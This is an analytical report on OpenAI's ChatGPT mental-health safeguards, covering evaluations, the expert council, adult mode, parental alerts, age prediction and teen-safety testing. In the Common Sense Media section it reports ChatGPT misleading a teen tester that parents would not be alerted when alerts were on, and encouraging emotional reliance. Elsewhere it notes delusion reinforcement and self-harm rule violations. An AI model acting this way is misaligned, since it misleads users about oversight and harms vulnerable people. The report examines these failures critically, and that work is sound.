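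Raicu noted that Steven Adler had warned, before the post appeared, that AI companies would be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". OpenAI did put the reduction of 65 to 80 percent under its headline. But it also volunteered figures from which readers could work out that more than a million people a week discuss suicide plans with ChatGPT, and a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to have done that.

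With the update, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before launching future models.

### Later tests, but no new estimates

OpenAI does not seem to have published a second set of estimates by December 2026. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million, a number that passed one billion by September, but did not revise the October shares. There is no public evidence on whether those shares still hold. If they do, at least 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

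By early 2026, OpenAI's models were scoring so well on some of its older tests that the results were no longer very useful. So before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes and tries to draw it into a bad answer. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, but only the last reply in its standard tests. This better matches how Hill's subjects got into trouble, since a long conversation can go wrong well before its end. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the new model did better than its predecessors on all the simulated mental health tests.

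For the same launch, OpenAI tried a check that avoids the bias of testing on old failures. It took recent conversations broadly typical of real use, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and estimated how often those answers would break OpenAI's rules. In the example OpenAI gave, it estimated that less than 0.05 percent of answers would violate its rules on harassment. An estimate of this kind for delusions would be far more informative than a score on hard cases.

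Progress has not been steady. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that 90.1 percent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in simulated self-harm conversations followed the rules, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced, so the share of replies that broke them had tripled. Sol still did better than the versions from before June, and its scores for mental health (98.1 percent) and emotional reliance (96.1 percent) were not significantly worse than its predecessor's. Because these rates are per reply, a score of 98 percent would mean one violation on average in a conversation with 50 replies, though the simulated users are deliberately more difficult than most real ones.

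OpenAI released Sol anyway. The company had seen no increase in undesired responses during live trials, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The live result is reassuring only if the trials were very large, and OpenAI did not publish their size. By OpenAI's estimate, about 0.05 percent of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a million messages would include only about 500 such messages.

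OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are not generally comparable because the tests and graders keep changing. The difference between the 92 percent of October 2025 and the 98.1 percent of August 2026 therefore does not reliably measure improvement. The August card also does not include GPT-4o, but the outside research group Transluce found that the newest models from several companies reinforced delusions and mania much less often than GPT-4o did.

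In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that others can run (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It consists of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The conversations cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, the focus of most earlier tests. OpenAI included both MentalHealthBench and the simulated conversations in its October system cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

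### The clinicians and the council

The clinicians who graded GPT-5's answers belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October work. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, some rated the answers of different models, and others analysed responses or gave general advice. The graders came from the same pool that had helped to define a good answer, though OpenAI described them as independent. The company did not say whether they knew which model had written each answer.

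The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a much smaller body, and it did not grade the answers. OpenAI announced it on 14 October 2025, a week after its first meeting. Its eight original members, whom Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* also listed, were mostly academic researchers:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies young people's use of social media
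- Mathilde Cerioli of the non-profit everyone.AI, who studies AI and child development
- Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, who uses computational methods to study mental health online
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College, a psychologist who also makes digital games for mental health
- Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies technology for treating depression and anxiety
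- Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, who studies human behaviour and technology
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who led a large health foundation in California

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said the council would advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The clearest example of the members' influence came before the council was formally created, when OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to word its alerts to parents.

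None of the council's eight members specialized in suicide prevention, as Belanger pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (2025). She wrote that this might disappoint the dozens of suicide prevention experts who had urged the company a month earlier to consult people who knew the research on what works. De Choudhury came closest, having carried out a 2023 study, partly funded by a suicide prevention foundation, which noted that therapy chatbots detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. OpenAI's Physician Network did include people with experience of crisis intervention, but they were to shape and test the model's answers, while the council was to advise on the company's broader approach, including which products and guardrails made sense.

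Some of the experts OpenAI picked had already raised concerns about AI. Mohr had said in 2024 that AI was not close to acting as a therapist, and Dennis-Tiwary had written that using such unreliable technology among children and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern".

By June 2026, OpenAI's web page about the council listed only six members. Johansen and Przybylski no longer appeared, although the page kept its original date and still called those listed "this initial group". OpenAI gave no reason on the page, and no other public explanation is known.

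### Adult mode

The council's advice soon conflicted with a product plan. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. When many people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

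The council's members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026, though the company had already told them that it intended to go ahead. They argued that erotic chat could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get access to it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

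The case for adult mode was that adults should be free to choose what they talk about, and Altman also suggested that it would help growth and revenue. OpenAI's October estimates gave some support to the council's worry about dependence, since they implied that 1.2 million people a week might already be unusually attached to a chatbot that did not offer erotica. OpenAI employees raised similar concerns about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships. The company's age prediction system was also a practical obstacle, because it had at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults.

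In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, planned for the first quarter, but insisted that it was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the retreat to opposition from all three groups. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

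The council therefore got the outcome it had asked for, but how much it contributed is unclear. Its objections alone did not persuade OpenAI in January. When the company postponed the launch in March, it said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and also cited internal concerns and technical problems. Investors, unlike the council, could make it costly for OpenAI to ignore them.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date in early September 2026. OpenAI's August system card describes an extra filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age.

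## Protections for teenagers and alerts to other people

Adam Raine's mother received no warning that her son was in danger. On 29 September 2025, nearly five weeks after the family sued, OpenAI released parental controls that could warn parents of such danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent invites a teenager to connect their accounts, and the controls take effect once the teenager accepts. Teenagers can also invite a parent. ChatGPT then automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only parents can switch these limits off.

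Parents can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT does not work, and turn off voice mode, image generation, memory and the use of the teenager's chats to train models. No setting lets them read the chats. Parents can't stop a teenager from unlinking the account, but OpenAI notifies them if it happens. A teenager can avoid both the controls and the notification by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in.

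OpenAI had consulted Common Sense Media, the non-profit that also tested GPT-5. Robbie Torney, who directs the non-profit's AI programs, called the controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement and said they worked best alongside family rules and conversation.

### From a message to an alert

Suppose a 15-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's tells ChatGPT she wants to die. A classifier first has to detect the danger. It may miss a hint or slang, or wrongly flag a song lyric or an essay about a novel. If it flags her message, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. They may misread a stranger's tone or get to the message too late. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. The parent may be asleep or react in a way that makes things worse.

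OpenAI admitted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought this better than staying silent. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it adds some delay and means a stranger reads the chat. OpenAI later set a one-hour target for that delay. In September 2025, it was also working out when to call emergency services if a life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent. A month earlier, its policy had been not to refer self-harm cases to the police.

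The argument for alerting parents is that they can do things a chatbot can't, such as staying with the child or taking her to a doctor. But some teenagers confide in ChatGPT because it is not their parent. If they learn that their parents may find out what they wrote, they may stop writing or switch to an unlinked account, where there are no alerts. Other teenagers are in danger from a parent. OpenAI promised to share only what a parent needs to protect the teenager. That keeps the details private but still reveals the crisis, which may be enough to anger an abusive parent. In August OpenAI had suggested letting teenagers name an emergency contact, which could have helped in these cases, but the September alerts went to the linked parent.

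Teenagers need to know when OpenAI will alert their parents, whatever threshold it chooses. In September 2026, ChatGPT assured a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, even though the tester was using a linked account with alerts turned on.

### Age prediction

Controls that depend on an invitation reach a family only if someone in it knows about them and the teenager agrees. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky wrote that parental controls on social media had failed to help most families because people did not understand or adopt them. A teenager who hides a crisis from her parents is also unlikely to accept their invitation.

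In January 2026 OpenAI said it would use age prediction to automatically give users under 18 a version of ChatGPT meant for them. A machine learning model estimates a user's age from the age of the account, the hours and patterns of use, the topics of conversation and the user's stated age. When OpenAI announced the parental controls, it had promised to apply teen settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through an outside verification service.

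This default makes sense because a 13-year-old in the adult version loses protections without anyone noticing, while an adult in the teen version only has to go through an annoying age check. Still, at the error rate of about 12 percent that had complicated OpenAI's plans for adult mode, the system would misclassify about 120,000 of every million minors as adults. OpenAI could lower that number by treating more adults as teenagers, but adults had already complained about paternalism when the company introduced safety routing.

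Age prediction can turn on content limits for a teenager, but even perfect prediction can't supply a parent's email address. Parents who haven't linked their account to their teenager's would still get no alerts.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and other features, rather than a separate app or model, that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, said the aim was to make ChatGPT safe "even if you don't use parental controls". The content limits that had previously required a linked account now applied by default.

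By the summer of 2026, the alerts to linked parents had expanded to cover violent activity as well as suicide and self-harm. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders with the August launch but did not switch them on until 10 September.

The launch came with updated rules for under-18s in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave. The model should not present itself as a teenager's friend unprompted, suggest that it has feelings for the user, claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body. It should refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play even when it isn't graphic, and it should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

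These rules are OpenAI's most direct attempt to prevent emotional reliance, but one of the new features works against that aim. Torney and Radesky pointed out that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

### The Common Sense Media test

Common Sense Media's research arm tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

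Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit sexual or romantic role-play, and it generally did not help with self-harm or restrictive eating. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote in crises to be sound. The institute was more worried about whether ChatGPT directed teenagers to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the replies to those 201 prompts changed as follows:

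| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any resource (a hotline, a professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the third row. That figure changed by only about six replies out of 201, and it doesn't count referrals to a trusted adult, which ChatGPT made more often than before. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss. They dropped from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, and from 63 to 3 percent for depression. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained a question, such as whether the teenager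 was safe at that moment, but afterwards only 13 percent did.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause these differences. The cause matters more to OpenAI's engineers than to a parent, who has to rely on the combined effect of the model and the settings.

The rules against acting like a friend seem to have had little effect. When a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same answer before the launch. ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT itself. During a conversation about hearing voices after days without sleep, the app interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. A person in that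 state is a bad judge of replies, and OpenAI had already seen in April 2025 that a model can cause problems when it learns too much from users' preferences.

### The missing alerts

In a separate test of the parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent account and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

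The institute's main tests produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account, including 541 that the psychiatrists had marked as calling for a crisis resource. These prompts produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis message and the other three days after. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account produced two more, both within an hour of the relevant tests. Those two gave the general subject of the conversation but not its time, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the conversations continued. Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating.

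OpenAI said the findings were inaccurate because most of the alert testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to its help pages. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but did not say how many. The institute stood by its interpretation.

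If a few of those conversations took place after the three hours, the delay can't explain every missing alert. But the institute's evidence doesn't establish its own explanation, that alerts depend on a history of sensitive chats and not on how serious a message is. The accounts that produced alerts had a long history, but they had also been linked for much longer, and they were paid accounts while the new ones were free. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then hold one explicit conversation on each. The delay is also a weakness in itself, because a frightened parent may link the accounts on the evening the alerts are needed.

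One of the four characters was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure in all four cases, but an alert to her father might have put her in more danger.

The test of age prediction has a similar problem, because it ended too early to show that age prediction fails. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote about middle school and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but after about 1,000 prompts over seven days it had still not moved them to the teen version. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios it deliberately waits for several signals and may take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. Yet a two-week wait is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to apply teen settings whenever it is unsure, since a user who says she is 13 gives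 it good reason to be unsure.

OpenAI said its own larger data showed more crisis hotline messages reaching under-18s during the same period. The total could also have risen because more teenagers were in crisis or more were using ChatGPT, so OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

Common Sense Media was already critical of ChatGPT before this verdict, despite Torney's "good starting point" comment a year earlier. Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" less than four weeks after the parental controls came out, and in November 2025 it rated ChatGPT's mental health support an "Unacceptable Risk". It also receives money from OpenAI, so it isn't obviously hostile to the company. Torney told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who believed the announcements would expect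 ChatGPT to tell them if their child was in trouble. Parents who expect this may watch their children less closely.

### Trusted Contact

By May 2026 OpenAI had also introduced an alert for adult users, an idea it had mentioned in its post on the day of the Raine story. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets a user name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. Trained reviewers then look at the case. If they agree that it is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message with the general reason and advice on how to talk about it, but no part of the chat.

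Letting the user pick the person and remove them at any time avoids much of the conflict over teenagers' privacy. Someone with an abusive relative can choose a friend instead. The warning gives the user a chance to reach out first, but someone who doesn't want help could also use it as a cue to stop typing.

The feature works only if the user has named a contact in advance, and the people most at risk may have nobody to name. It also covers only self-harm, so it probably would not have alerted a friend of Brooks, although a call from a sceptical friend might have helped him.

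### Whether the reviewers can keep up

Both kinds of alert pass through human reviewers, and OpenAI says it tries to review them in under an hour. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the tiny group that reads through millions of ChatGPT messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content. OpenAI has a privacy reason to keep the group small. In a post opposing The New York Times' demand for users' chats in a legal dispute, OpenAI said that under its long-term plans only serious misuse and critical risks might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that other people were reading users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models.

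The review work could grow quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose that 1 percent of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent had a linked parent or a Trusted Contact, each produced one flag a week, and each review took five minutes. That would be 12,000 reviews a week, or full-time work for 25 people. If only one flag in eleven were genuine, as in the earlier example of screening for something rare, OpenAI would need about 275 people. If 10 percent of those at risk also signed up, it would need about 2,750, before allowing for nights and weekends.

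These inputs are guesses, but they show that low uptake keeps the reviewers' workload down. If OpenAI persuades many more families to link their accounts, it will have to hire many more reviewers, flag fewer messages or let alerts go out without human review. A review backlog may have delayed the alert that took three days in the summer of 2026, or the classifier may have been slow to flag anything. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many messages it flags, how many of those lead to an alert and how long reviews take.
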